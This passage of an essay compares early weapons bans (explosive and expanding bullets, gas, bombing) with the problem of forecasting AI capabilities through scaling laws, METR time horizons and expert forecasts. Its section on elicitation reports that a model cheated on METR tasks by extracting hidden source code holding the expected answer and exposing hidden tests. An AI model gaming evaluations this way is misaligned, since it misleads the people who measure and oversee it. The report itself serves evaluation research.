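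Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch and can affect even the judgment of whether a weapon works. Between the world wars, the U.S. Navy developed a secret magnetic exploder for its torpedoes and ran very few live tests, partly to save money. Its submarines went to war in 1941 with torpedoes that often ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode. The navy took almost two years to find and fix the faults, and for much of that time its weapons experts blamed the crews.

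More often secrecy hides the rival's programme, so a government has to guess about relative advantage and about which defences the other side has prepared, as the American government did in its 1969 review of biological weapons. Published studies of forecasting can provide little evidence about such errors. Kott and Perconti excluded technologies too sensitive to assess from open sources, so their good results apply to weapons that people could discuss in public.

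### The assumption that a rival thinks alike

Intelligence analysts call it mirror-imaging when people fill gaps in their knowledge of a rival with what they know about themselves. Churchill's view of what a civilised power would do with submarines is one example, and the Soviet belief in a hidden American biological programme is probably another.

The habit distorts judgments of relative advantage, because a rival with different geography or fears may gain far more from the same weapon. It also leads states to overlook possible uses of the weapon. In February 1941 the U.S. Navy Department advised that torpedoes dropped from aircraft needed about 75 feet of water, which made Pearl Harbor, at roughly 40 feet, look safe. The advice fairly described the torpedoes the Americans knew. The department revised it in June, warning that no anchorage was necessarily safe, but the fleet still had no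 torpedo nets in December. By then Japanese engineers had fitted their torpedoes with wooden fins that kept them from diving too deep.

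## Does not knowing a weapon's value help or hinder a ban?

Governments misjudge weapons often enough that an early ban is always partly a gamble. Not knowing a weapon's value can make governments more willing to sign, because none of them can tell whom the ban will hurt. It can also make them less willing, because the weapon they give up might decide a war. Which effect is stronger depends largely on what exactly they don't know.

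David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become slow and expensive. An ICRC (2019) blog article uses this dilemma to ask whether states should regulate autonomous weapons before armies use them in battle. Research on bargaining suggests that early ignorance can also be an advantage.

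### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan explained the advantage of not knowing. People who choose a rule that will apply widely and for a long time can't predict how it will affect them in each case, so they have reason to choose one that treats everybody tolerably. Card players may easily agree before the deal on a rule they would quarrel about after seeing their hands. Brennan and Buchanan called this kind of ignorance the veil of uncertainty. Unlike the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to imagine not knowing their own place in society, they had in mind uncertainty that people really face.

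Oran Young, a political scientist, applied the idea to governments in *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), which is mainly about natural resources and the environment. He argued that negotiators who can't foresee how an agreement will affect their own country have more reason to look for terms that suit everyone.

Uncertainty about a weapon's value helps a ban most when states can't tell who would gain more from the weapon. This fits the votes at The Hague in 1899, when delegates voted to ban gas shells but not submarines. They could tell who would gain from submarines but not who would gain from gas shells. However, gas shells also seemed to be worth little, which would also explain the vote to ban them, so the comparison doesn't prove that uncertainty about who would gain made the difference.

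A new weapon also has few defenders. No branch of the armed forces has built its plans around it, and a state that renounces it has nothing to destroy. Watts finds that states accept limits on using widely deployed weapons more readily than outright bans on them. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions (bombs or shells that scatter many small explosives) began around 1970, when armies already relied on such weapons, and took decades to produce treaties banning them. The United States, Russia and China, which had invested heavily in both, have joined neither ban.

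### What two rivals would lose in a race

An invented example shows how far the veil can help. Two states can either ban a weapon or race to build it. Racing costs each of them 10. The state that ends up with the better weapon then takes 30 from the other, perhaps in territory or trade. A ban that both obey leaves each of them at zero. If a state has a probability *p* of coming out ahead, its expected result from the race is:

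30*p* − 30(1 − *p*) − 10 = 60*p* − 40

At even odds the expected result is −10, so both states prefer the ban. The expected result reaches zero when *p* is two-thirds, and a state more confident than that refuses the ban.

| State A's chance of leading | A's expected result from racing | B's expected result from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | −10 |
| 60% | −4 | −16 |
| 67% | 0 | −20 |
| 80% | +8 | −28 |
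| 100% | +20 | −40 |

The race always leaves the two states 20 worse off in total, so even a state that is certain to lead could gain from a ban if its rival paid it enough. State A would want at least 20, and B would benefit from paying anything up to 40. James Fearon, a political scientist, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when some settlement would leave both better off. Two of his answers also apply to arms races. A state that claims to be ahead has a motive to exaggerate, and it can't easily prove its claim without showing the rival its designs. The leading state may also doubt that the payments will continue once it has stopped work and lost its lead.

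The table assumes that both states agree on the odds. If each is 70 per cent sure of leading, each expects to gain 2 and refuses the ban, though at least one must be wrong. The veil of uncertainty therefore helps a ban only if governments recognise that they do not know who will lead, and a confident general staff may not. Shared pessimism instead favours restraint. If Price is right that American and German officers each thought the other side better prepared for gas warfare, both had a reason to avoid it.

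Whether a state accepts a ban also depends on how much the winner of the race would gain. If racing costs *c* and the winner takes *S* from the loser, a state refuses the ban when it thinks its chance of leading is above ½ + *c*/(2*S*). If *c* is 10 and *S* is 30, that threshold is two-thirds. If *S* is 300, it falls to just under 52 per cent, so a state will refuse if it thinks it is even slightly ahead. States may therefore refuse to ban a major weapon even when they are as unsure who will lead as they were about a minor weapon they agreed to ban.

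These figures also hold only if a state weighs gains and losses equally. Bans are easier to reach when states mind losses more than they value equal gains. For example, a government that minds losing 30 twice as much as it values winning 30 would refuse a ban only if it were more than 78 per cent sure of leading.

### A small chance of a decisive weapon

So far both states have obeyed the ban. Suppose instead that there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival will cheat without anyone detecting it. Suppose too that a state loses 1,000 if the weapon proves decisive and only the rival has it. If *q* is the chance that the weapon proves decisive, the two choices compare as follows:

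- expected loss under the ban: 20% × *q* × 1,000 = 200*q*
- expected loss from racing at even odds: 10

The ban is the worse choice when 200*q* is more than 10, or when *q* is more than 5 per cent. A government that was 94 per cent sure the weapon would not decide a war would therefore still choose to race.

This result assumes that the state never cheats, and so gains nothing from the ban's weakness, that it can respond in time to any cheating it detects, and that a secret weapon does no damage unless it is decisive. If even an ordinary secret weapon allowed the cheater to take the usual 30, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent.

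The most doubtful assumption is that racing costs 10 however powerful the weapon turns out to be. This is reasonable if both racers get the weapon at about the same time and deter each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union roughly did with hydrogen bombs. But if only the winner gets a decisive weapon, each side could gain or lose 1,000, and the expected cost of racing stays at 10 only because those chances cancel out. A government that weighed the loss twice as heavily as the gain would put the cost of racing at 10 + 500*q* and the cost of the ban at 400*q*. It would then prefer the ban however likely the weapon was to prove decisive.

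Detection matters just as much. If the chance of undetected cheating falls from 20 to 2 per cent, the threshold in the original calculation rises from 5 to 50 per cent. Two earlier negotiations fit this pattern. Washington accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections, and fear of cheating helped to block a ban on bombers.

A ban is therefore easier to agree on when states don't know who will lead, but harder when they don't know whether the weapon could be decisive. An early ban has the best chance when states are unsure who would gain but fairly confident that nobody would gain much. Governments that signed early bans often knew little about the weapon's value, but they were fairly sure it was low.

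### Why better inspection is hard to arrange

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) explains that states can't simply agree to more inspection because inspectors who can see whether a state is complying may also learn where its forces are and how to attack them. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can see enough to catch cheating without making the inspected state less safe.

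This problem is probably worse for immature weapons. Much of the evidence of cheating is in laboratories rather than barracks, and a state that doesn't know what its research is worth can't tell how much it would give away by opening those laboratories to inspectors.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) adds two features of the technology itself: how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely integrated, so cooperation is hardest when both are true. A state can judge these features before it knows a weapon's military value, but only if it knows roughly what form the weapon will take.

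Negotiators often have to define a weapon before engineers have settled on a design, so they may describe the wrong thing, as the delegates of 1899 did when they banned gas in projectiles but not gas from cylinders. A broader definition would avoid such gaps but would also cover more things that states want to keep.

Opponents of an early ban can also point out that nobody has shown the weapon to be harmful. Supporters usually reply with an analogy, as the Red Cross did when it compared lasers with the gas that blinded soldiers in 1918. An analogy can persuade people, but it is weak evidence about a weapon that nobody has used.

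### Explosive and expanding bullets

The two nineteenth-century bans on bullets show how states dealt with these problems. The first was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, reprinted in the ICRC's commemorative edition, *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (2018). The parties renounced any projectile under 400 grams that was explosive or filled with inflammable material. They reasoned in the preamble that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling men is enough for this.

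By this reasoning, the explosive bullet had little military value against infantry, because an ordinary bullet could already disable a man. It was also easy to define, since the weight limit separated it from artillery shells, which armies did not intend to give up.

Britain was less sure that it could do without such ammunition everywhere. In *‘Explosive Missals’*, Keefer (2014) challenges the traditional view that the declaration was a humanitarian agreement, arguing that Britain wanted advanced technology to make up for its small army and tried to avoid restrictions on using it in imperial wars. The declaration applied only between its parties, nearly all of them European, and stopped applying if an outside state joined a war between them. Britain could therefore sign without giving up explosive bullets in its colonial wars.

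The expanding bullet had a hard metal jacket that left its soft core exposed at the tip, so it flattened and widened in the body. Soldiers called it the dum-dum, after the arsenal near Calcutta where the British made it. *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026) reports that British troops had complained that the ordinary bullets of their new small-bore rifle failed to stop men who were charging them. Britain used expanding bullets on the north-west frontier of India and in Sudan in 1898.

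The 1899 ban on expanding bullets was early only in a limited sense. Britain had already used them in colonial wars and thought them indispensable there, while few other armies used them. Every delegate knew that Britain would lose most from a ban. As Chas notes, the other governments could achieve a limit on arms while giving up little themselves. The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the subject, and only Britain and the United States voted against a ban.

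The evidence of harm from the dum-dum was poor. The German surgeon Paul von Bruns had fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and reported terrible wounds. But he used soft-nosed Mauser ammunition, like that used by big-game hunters, and the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, objected that the dum-dum was built differently. The Scottish surgeon Alexander Ogston argued that a bullet's speed and weight caused most of the damage, and that all modern rifle bullets caused dreadful injuries. Captain Crozier, the American delegate who had secured the five-year limit on the balloon ban, complained that the conference had condemned the dum-dum "without proof".

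Crozier had a reasonable point, but it did not change the vote. Lack of evidence seems to hinder a ban mainly when a state that would be disadvantaged by the ban can block it, and Britain could not block this one. Ardagh weakened his case by claiming that "savage" opponents, unlike civilised soldiers, kept charging after several wounds. A Russian delegate called his ideas contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age.

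Britain could stay outside the declaration, but its critics made expanding bullets embarrassing to use. It went back to its traditional bullet in the Boer War of 1899–1902, and by the time it joined the ban in 1907 it had abandoned all plans to use expanding bullets in combat. Its military delegates had advised joining only if everyone else did, because they feared facing an enemy with bullets Britain lacked. The International Criminal Court's 1998 statute makes using expanding bullets in war a crime, in almost the same words as the 1899 declaration.

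These bans succeeded without much help from states' uncertainty about what the weapons would be worth to them. In 1868 the weapon seemed to add little military value, and states that wanted to use it elsewhere still could. In 1899 one state valued the weapon highly, but the others could adopt a rule without that state and wait for it to join.

### Votes from states that fear the weapon

Expecting a weapon to be valuable usually makes states harder to persuade to ban it, but it can also win votes for a ban. Scholars who have compared the early rules on explosive bullets, bombing and blinding lasers point out that some states support a ban because they expect the weapon to work and fear that a rival will benefit. Britain, for example, supported a ban on aerial bombing in 1907. The scholars add that Britain may have misjudged its own interests, because aircraft could also have strengthened its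 naval defences. A similar fear partly explains why Britain's rivals were enthusiastic about the ban on expanding bullets, which they associated with British power.

The worked example supports this claim but also shows its limits. A state with a 20 per cent chance of leading expects to lose 28 from a race, so it has good reason to campaign for a ban. But its rival expects to gain 8 from the race and will stay out of the ban. Votes at a conference are a poor measure of a ban's worth, because the conference can adopt the text without the rival, and the ban will then bind mostly states that were unlikely to have the weapon first. This happened to the bombing ban in 1907.

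Fear helps a ban more when the leading state shares it, as the United States did with blinding lasers in 1995. A state can be ahead in a technology and still expect to be worse off if every state has it. The simple example leaves out this case because it allows only one state to come out ahead.

How close a weapon is to being ready affects both how much people fear it and how much they know about it. Renic argues in *New Blog post* that the best chance to control autonomous weapons will probably come when people expect a battle-ready version soon. Blinding lasers fit this argument well, since governments took the proposed ban more seriously once the weapons were on sale.

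But a state whose weapon is nearly ready knows that it is ahead, which can end the uncertainty about who would gain most from the weapon. The United States was in this position with multiple-warhead missiles in 1969–70, and no ban followed. Waiting to seek a ban until a weapon is almost ready therefore makes sense if its value looks modest, but is risky if one state is about to take a large lead.

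### Do failed rules help later ones?

The comparison of the three early bans also argues more broadly that an early rule has lasting value even if it fails, because later negotiators can reuse its wording and principles. On this view, people should judge a rule first by its immediate results and then by what others build on it.

The bullet bans provide the best evidence. In 1898 members of the British Parliament asked whether the dum-dum bullet broke the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration. The government replied that the bullet did not explode, but it had more trouble answering the charge that the bullet violated the declaration's spirit. At The Hague the next year, the president of the commission discussing the bullet told the British that the proposed wording resembled language they had approved in 1868. The final Hague declaration refers to the St Petersburg Declaration in its opening lines.

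This shows that an early rule can help a later one, but the 1868 rule had not failed by 1899. Its later history is less clear. The scholars consider the ban on explosive bullets largely unchallenged, while Watts writes that it is widely regarded as obsolete. Several armies have fielded explosive rounds weighing far less than the 400-gram limit for use against light vehicles, arguing that the ban does not cover rounds intended for equipment. The Red Cross holds that firing explosive bullets at people violates customary law, which binds states even without a treaty, but the United States rejects a rule that broad.

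Watts concludes that customary law probably still prohibits only rounds designed or used to explode in the human body. If so, the weight limit has mostly failed, but the idea behind it has survived in a narrower form.

Gas is a fairer test of the claim, because the 1899 ban did fail. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 refers to earlier treaties in its preamble, so negotiators certainly used the older law. According to an article from the Hoover Institution, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended the law to production and possession and created an organisation with strong powers of inspection. But by 1925 governments had seen gas injure hundreds of thousands of soldiers, and they might well have acted without the 1899 declaration. The record isn't enough to separate the influence of the failed rule from that of the war.

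The evidence from bombing is weaker. Early rules did make governments feel they had to justify their bombing. When France bombed German factories in 1915, it said the factories were making poison gas. In the 1930s the League of Nations cited the unratified Hague Rules of Air Warfare when it condemned bombing in Spain and China. States did not adopt detailed rules on air attacks against targets on land until 1977, after bombing had killed several hundred thousand civilians in Germany and Japan alone. Those rules limit what aircraft may attack, which is far less than the ban on bombing Russia had wanted in 1899.

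Some failed rules led to almost nothing. Watts describes a church council's reported ban on crossbows in 1139, though one commentary suggests the canon was about betting on archery. By the fourteenth century some cities required their citizens to own a crossbow, and only firearms eventually replaced it. More recently, states agreed on rules for submarine attacks on merchant ships in 1922, 1930 and 1936, and both sides broke them in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules but did not base his sentence on this, partly because the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific.

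An early rule can also do harm. Chas discusses the concern that the delegates made other modern ammunition seem acceptable by condemning one type of bullet. In 1914 a British surgeon noted that Germany's new pointed bullet, which the ban did not cover, tended to tumble inside the body and cause terrible wounds.

The claim is also hard to disprove, because critics can never finally call a rule a failure if it could still turn out to be useful at any time in the following century. A more modest claim is well supported, that failed rules can give later negotiators useful wording and make violations harder to defend. The later successes mostly came after people had seen what the weapon did, so a government should not sign a weak ban expecting a strong one to follow.

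### Treaty terms for an uncertain value

Negotiators who don't know a weapon's value can limit the harm from misjudging it by adding an expiry clause, which ends the ban on a set date unless the parties renew it. This lowers the stakes of signing because, as Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the longer an agreement will last, the more a state can gain by holding out for better terms. Long agreements can therefore be harder to reach, even though they may be easier to enforce.

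In the worked example, a government might refuse a permanent ban but accept one for the years in which it thinks the chance of a decisive weapon is below 5 per cent. The danger is that the ban will expire just as the weapon becomes useful, as the five-year ban on bombing from balloons did.

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem. Some states without nuclear weapons were unwilling to renounce them forever, so the parties agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. They extended it indefinitely in 1995. Because the treaty would not have expired automatically, a few dissatisfied states could not end it by refusing to act. An expiry clause is less risky if the parties must decide how to continue the ban than if the ban ends unless they renew it.

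A review clause leaves a ban in force but commits the parties to discuss it again. The parties to the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration reserved the right to reach a new understanding when someone made "a precise proposition" about future improvements in weapons. Review conferences have since become common, and one produced the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons.

Review works only if states want to learn. In the late 1990s, meetings on the same convention considered an international facility to test bullet wounds, which could have supplied the evidence that Crozier had noted was missing in 1899. Watts reports that government representatives rejected the idea and kept small-calibre bullets off the agenda of the next review conference.

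Negotiators can also define a weapon by its purpose instead of its design. The Biological Weapons Convention allows agents only for peaceful purposes, so it covers organisms that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, whereas a list of named diseases would have become outdated. But inspectors can count bombs more easily than they can establish intentions, and a laboratory growing anthrax for a vaccine may look much like one growing it for a weapon. A definition by purpose therefore suits an immature weapon well, but it requires more inspection, which the convention lacked.

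The wording of such a definition can change its effect. Watts notes that an international declaration of 1874 condemned weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", while the English translation of the 1899 Hague regulations refers to weapons "of a nature to cause" it. The first phrase seems to require deliberate intention, and the second does not. A test of intention restricts states less, because a state judging its own intentions will usually find them acceptable. The difference still matters for expanding bullets, which Chas reports are illegal under the American military manual only if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury, while the British, Canadian and Australian manuals condemn them more generally.

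Exemptions protect uses that states already value, such as range-finding in the laser protocol. The limits of the 1868 declaration had a similar effect, since it did not cover artillery shells or colonial wars. Negotiators often need exemptions to reach agreement, but they can protect only the uses they know about. No delegate in 1868 could have asked for an exemption for firing explosive bullets at aircraft.

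Exceptions to a ban can also grow in number. Watts finds this happening with the ban on expanding bullets, for instance in hostage rescues, where a bullet that stays in its target is less likely to hit someone behind.

A right of withdrawal limits the harm to a state that undervalued a weapon when it agreed to a ban. The three weapons declarations of 1899 required a year's notice, and the Biological Weapons Convention requires three months. The landmine ban of 1997 requires six months, and a state at war when the notice runs out cannot leave until the war ends. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban. All five border Russia, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine they judged mines more useful for their defence than they had when they joined.

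The right to withdraw from a ban helps a state respond to open changes, such as new evidence about a weapon or a rival's public decision to build it. It does not help much against secret cheating, because a state may learn of the weapon only when an enemy uses it. Three months' notice would favor whoever left first if that state could field the weapon within three months of leaving but its rivals needed two years to respond. Negotiators need to know how quickly each side could build the weapon to choose a safe notice period, but for an immature weapon they have to guess this as well as its value.

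## Can AI capabilities be predicted before they appear?

Delegates at The Hague in 1899 had no way to calculate how soon an army would have a usable gas shell. AI developers can use a formula to predict one result of training quite accurately, and they can extrapolate from several years of test scores. But the formula does not predict what a system will be able to do, and forecasters have drawn very different conclusions from the scores.

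### Compute and loss

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a huge collection of writing, adjusting it to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. To calculate the loss, they take the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next and average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right piece a probability of about 14 per cent.

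In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training:

*L*(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^*α*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations), *C*₀ is a constant, and *α* is about 0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A loss of 2 would fall to about 1.78, and the typical probability would rise from 14 to 17 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute. Later versions of the formula usually add a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove.

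Such formulas have worked for real forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its technical report on the model (2023).

### From loss to useful ability

Users want a model to finish tasks, not just to have a low loss, and many tasks are a series of steps that must all go right. If a task has 20 steps, and the model has the same chance of success at each one and can't repair a mistake, its chance of finishing is the chance for one step raised to the twentieth power.

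| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 80 to 90 per cent still leaves it usually failing the whole task, but raising it to 99 per cent makes it usually succeed. Someone who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise, even though the success rate on each step had grown steadily. Real systems can sometimes detect and correct their errors, which makes the rise less steep.

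This arithmetic was central to a debate about "emergent abilities" that began in 2022. That year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wei, Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Scores rise sharply when only a perfect answer earns credit, as in the table, but often rise smoothly when partly correct answers earn some credit.

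Their reply did not settle the matter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appeared only once loss had fallen to a certain level, even on continuous measures. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models trained the same way from different random starting points can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), statistical models trained on past test results often overestimated later scores and predicted some emergent abilities that did not appear.

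Schaeffer and his colleagues were probably right about many of the curves, but a user who needs all 20 steps done still sees a sudden change. Partial scores help a forecaster only if someone collects them early and knows how good each step has to be.

### Predicting test scores since 2025

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 per cent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that two models trained with the same amount of compute can perform differently because they learned from different text.

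Predictions work better under controlled conditions. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fits a fairly simple formula to versions of one model family, Llama-2, and reports that the formula holds across a thousandfold range of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy followed a simple power law in compute when researchers kept the training method fixed. A company can make such predictions about its own models, but a foreign government usually can't because it does not know its rival's data or methods.

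Some test scores rise steadily with scale, while others level off or fall. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore replaces the single formula with a neural network trained on the earlier scores and losses of public models. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard curve. But the method needs earlier scores on an existing test, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

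The compute used in initial training has also become a less complete guide to capabilities. From late 2024, companies increasingly used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to build "reasoning models". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5 to about 25 per cent in less than a year, largely without larger training runs. Even a perfect forecast of the size of those runs would not have predicted most of this gain.

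### Time horizons

Another approach ignores compute and extrapolates from what models have done. METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

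*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* describes how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. It measures difficulty by the time a person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

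A model's risk of failure does not rise evenly with the length of a task. If every minute of human work carried the same risk, a model's 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes for 80 per cent success and 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent, a ratio of about one to ten. Tasks of the same length differ greatly in how well they suit a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

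METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In March it corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports a later estimate that put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.2 months.

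These figures differ because METR and others chose different starting dates, tasks and success rates. All of them assume exponential growth, which fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR does not fit a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. The trend therefore cannot be used to predict when exponential growth will end.

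### How forecasts have fared

Expert panels have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One wrong forecast doesn't prove that a panel is badly calibrated, but the institute found that the same people had also underestimated progress on other AI tests.

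The institute's newer panel, LEAP, surveys experts repeatedly over three years. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Some of LEAP's answers will be hard to score. The institute had to revise its first LEAP report, which had presented the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities even though the question asked how panelists would later judge AI progress.

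People who work closely with AI have underestimated it too. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

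Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasters have also expected too much, as in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, but Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do by more than a hundred times. By his figures, AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's tests gives task lengths 41 times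 as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Both criticisms can be right, because one concerns the pace of research and the other the length of task a system can finish reliably. Part of Naam's gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four, most of which probably reflects how much messier real work is than a test with a checkable answer.

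Naam's claim that progress on real work is slow is less convincing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. The length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time can stay almost the same while their success rate on longer tasks doubles. But these are OpenAI's own measurements of work its staff chose to delegate, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled test.

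ARC-AGI-3 shows how little warning a test can give of new AI capabilities. It consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent when it came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard setup for comparing models.

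The March scores were all close to zero, so nobody could have fitted a useful trend to them. If the puzzles are at all like the 20-step task, scores this low hide large differences in ability. A model that succeeded at 70 per cent of steps would finish about 0.1 per cent of tasks, and one that succeeded at 80 per cent would finish about 1 per cent.

### Elicitation

A score also depends on the testers' elicitation, which is the prompting, tooling and training needed to make an AI system show what it can do. Before the main test in each evaluation, METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability.

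GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent in another setup that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The first score is better for comparing models, because every model is tested the same way, while the second is a better guide to what a determined user could achieve. A government that tested a rival's model without such features would underestimate it, and a low score doesn't rule out someone finding a better way to use the model next month.

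Testers also have to decide which successes to count. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours if such runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. If time horizons double every four months, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

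It isn't obvious whether a model that finds a hidden answer instead of writing the program should pass or fail the test. It hasn't shown that it can write the program, but it has shown considerable skill at something else. METR therefore could not reduce the result to one reliable number, even though it had direct access to the model.

### When tests run out of hard tasks

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Once a model solves nearly all of them, the results no longer put a firm upper limit on the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months might have been partly a statistical artefact. In May METR added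 a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute has had the same problem with its cyber tests.

Harder tests are expensive. If two specialists each attempt 50 new tasks that take 32 hours apiece, the testers have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work before they test any models. By the time they finish, the new tasks may be too easy for the next models.

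Work that has no checkable answer is also hard to include in tests. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its sample of human testers is small and biased. METR had already acknowledged that its tasks involve no other agents, rarely penalize mistakes and can be scored automatically. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and so reward correct ones in training. It cautions that progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

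METR responded in November 2026 with an updated test, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It includes much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a forecaster who extended the software trend to all intellectual work would have been too optimistic about these tasks.

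### Trends and dates

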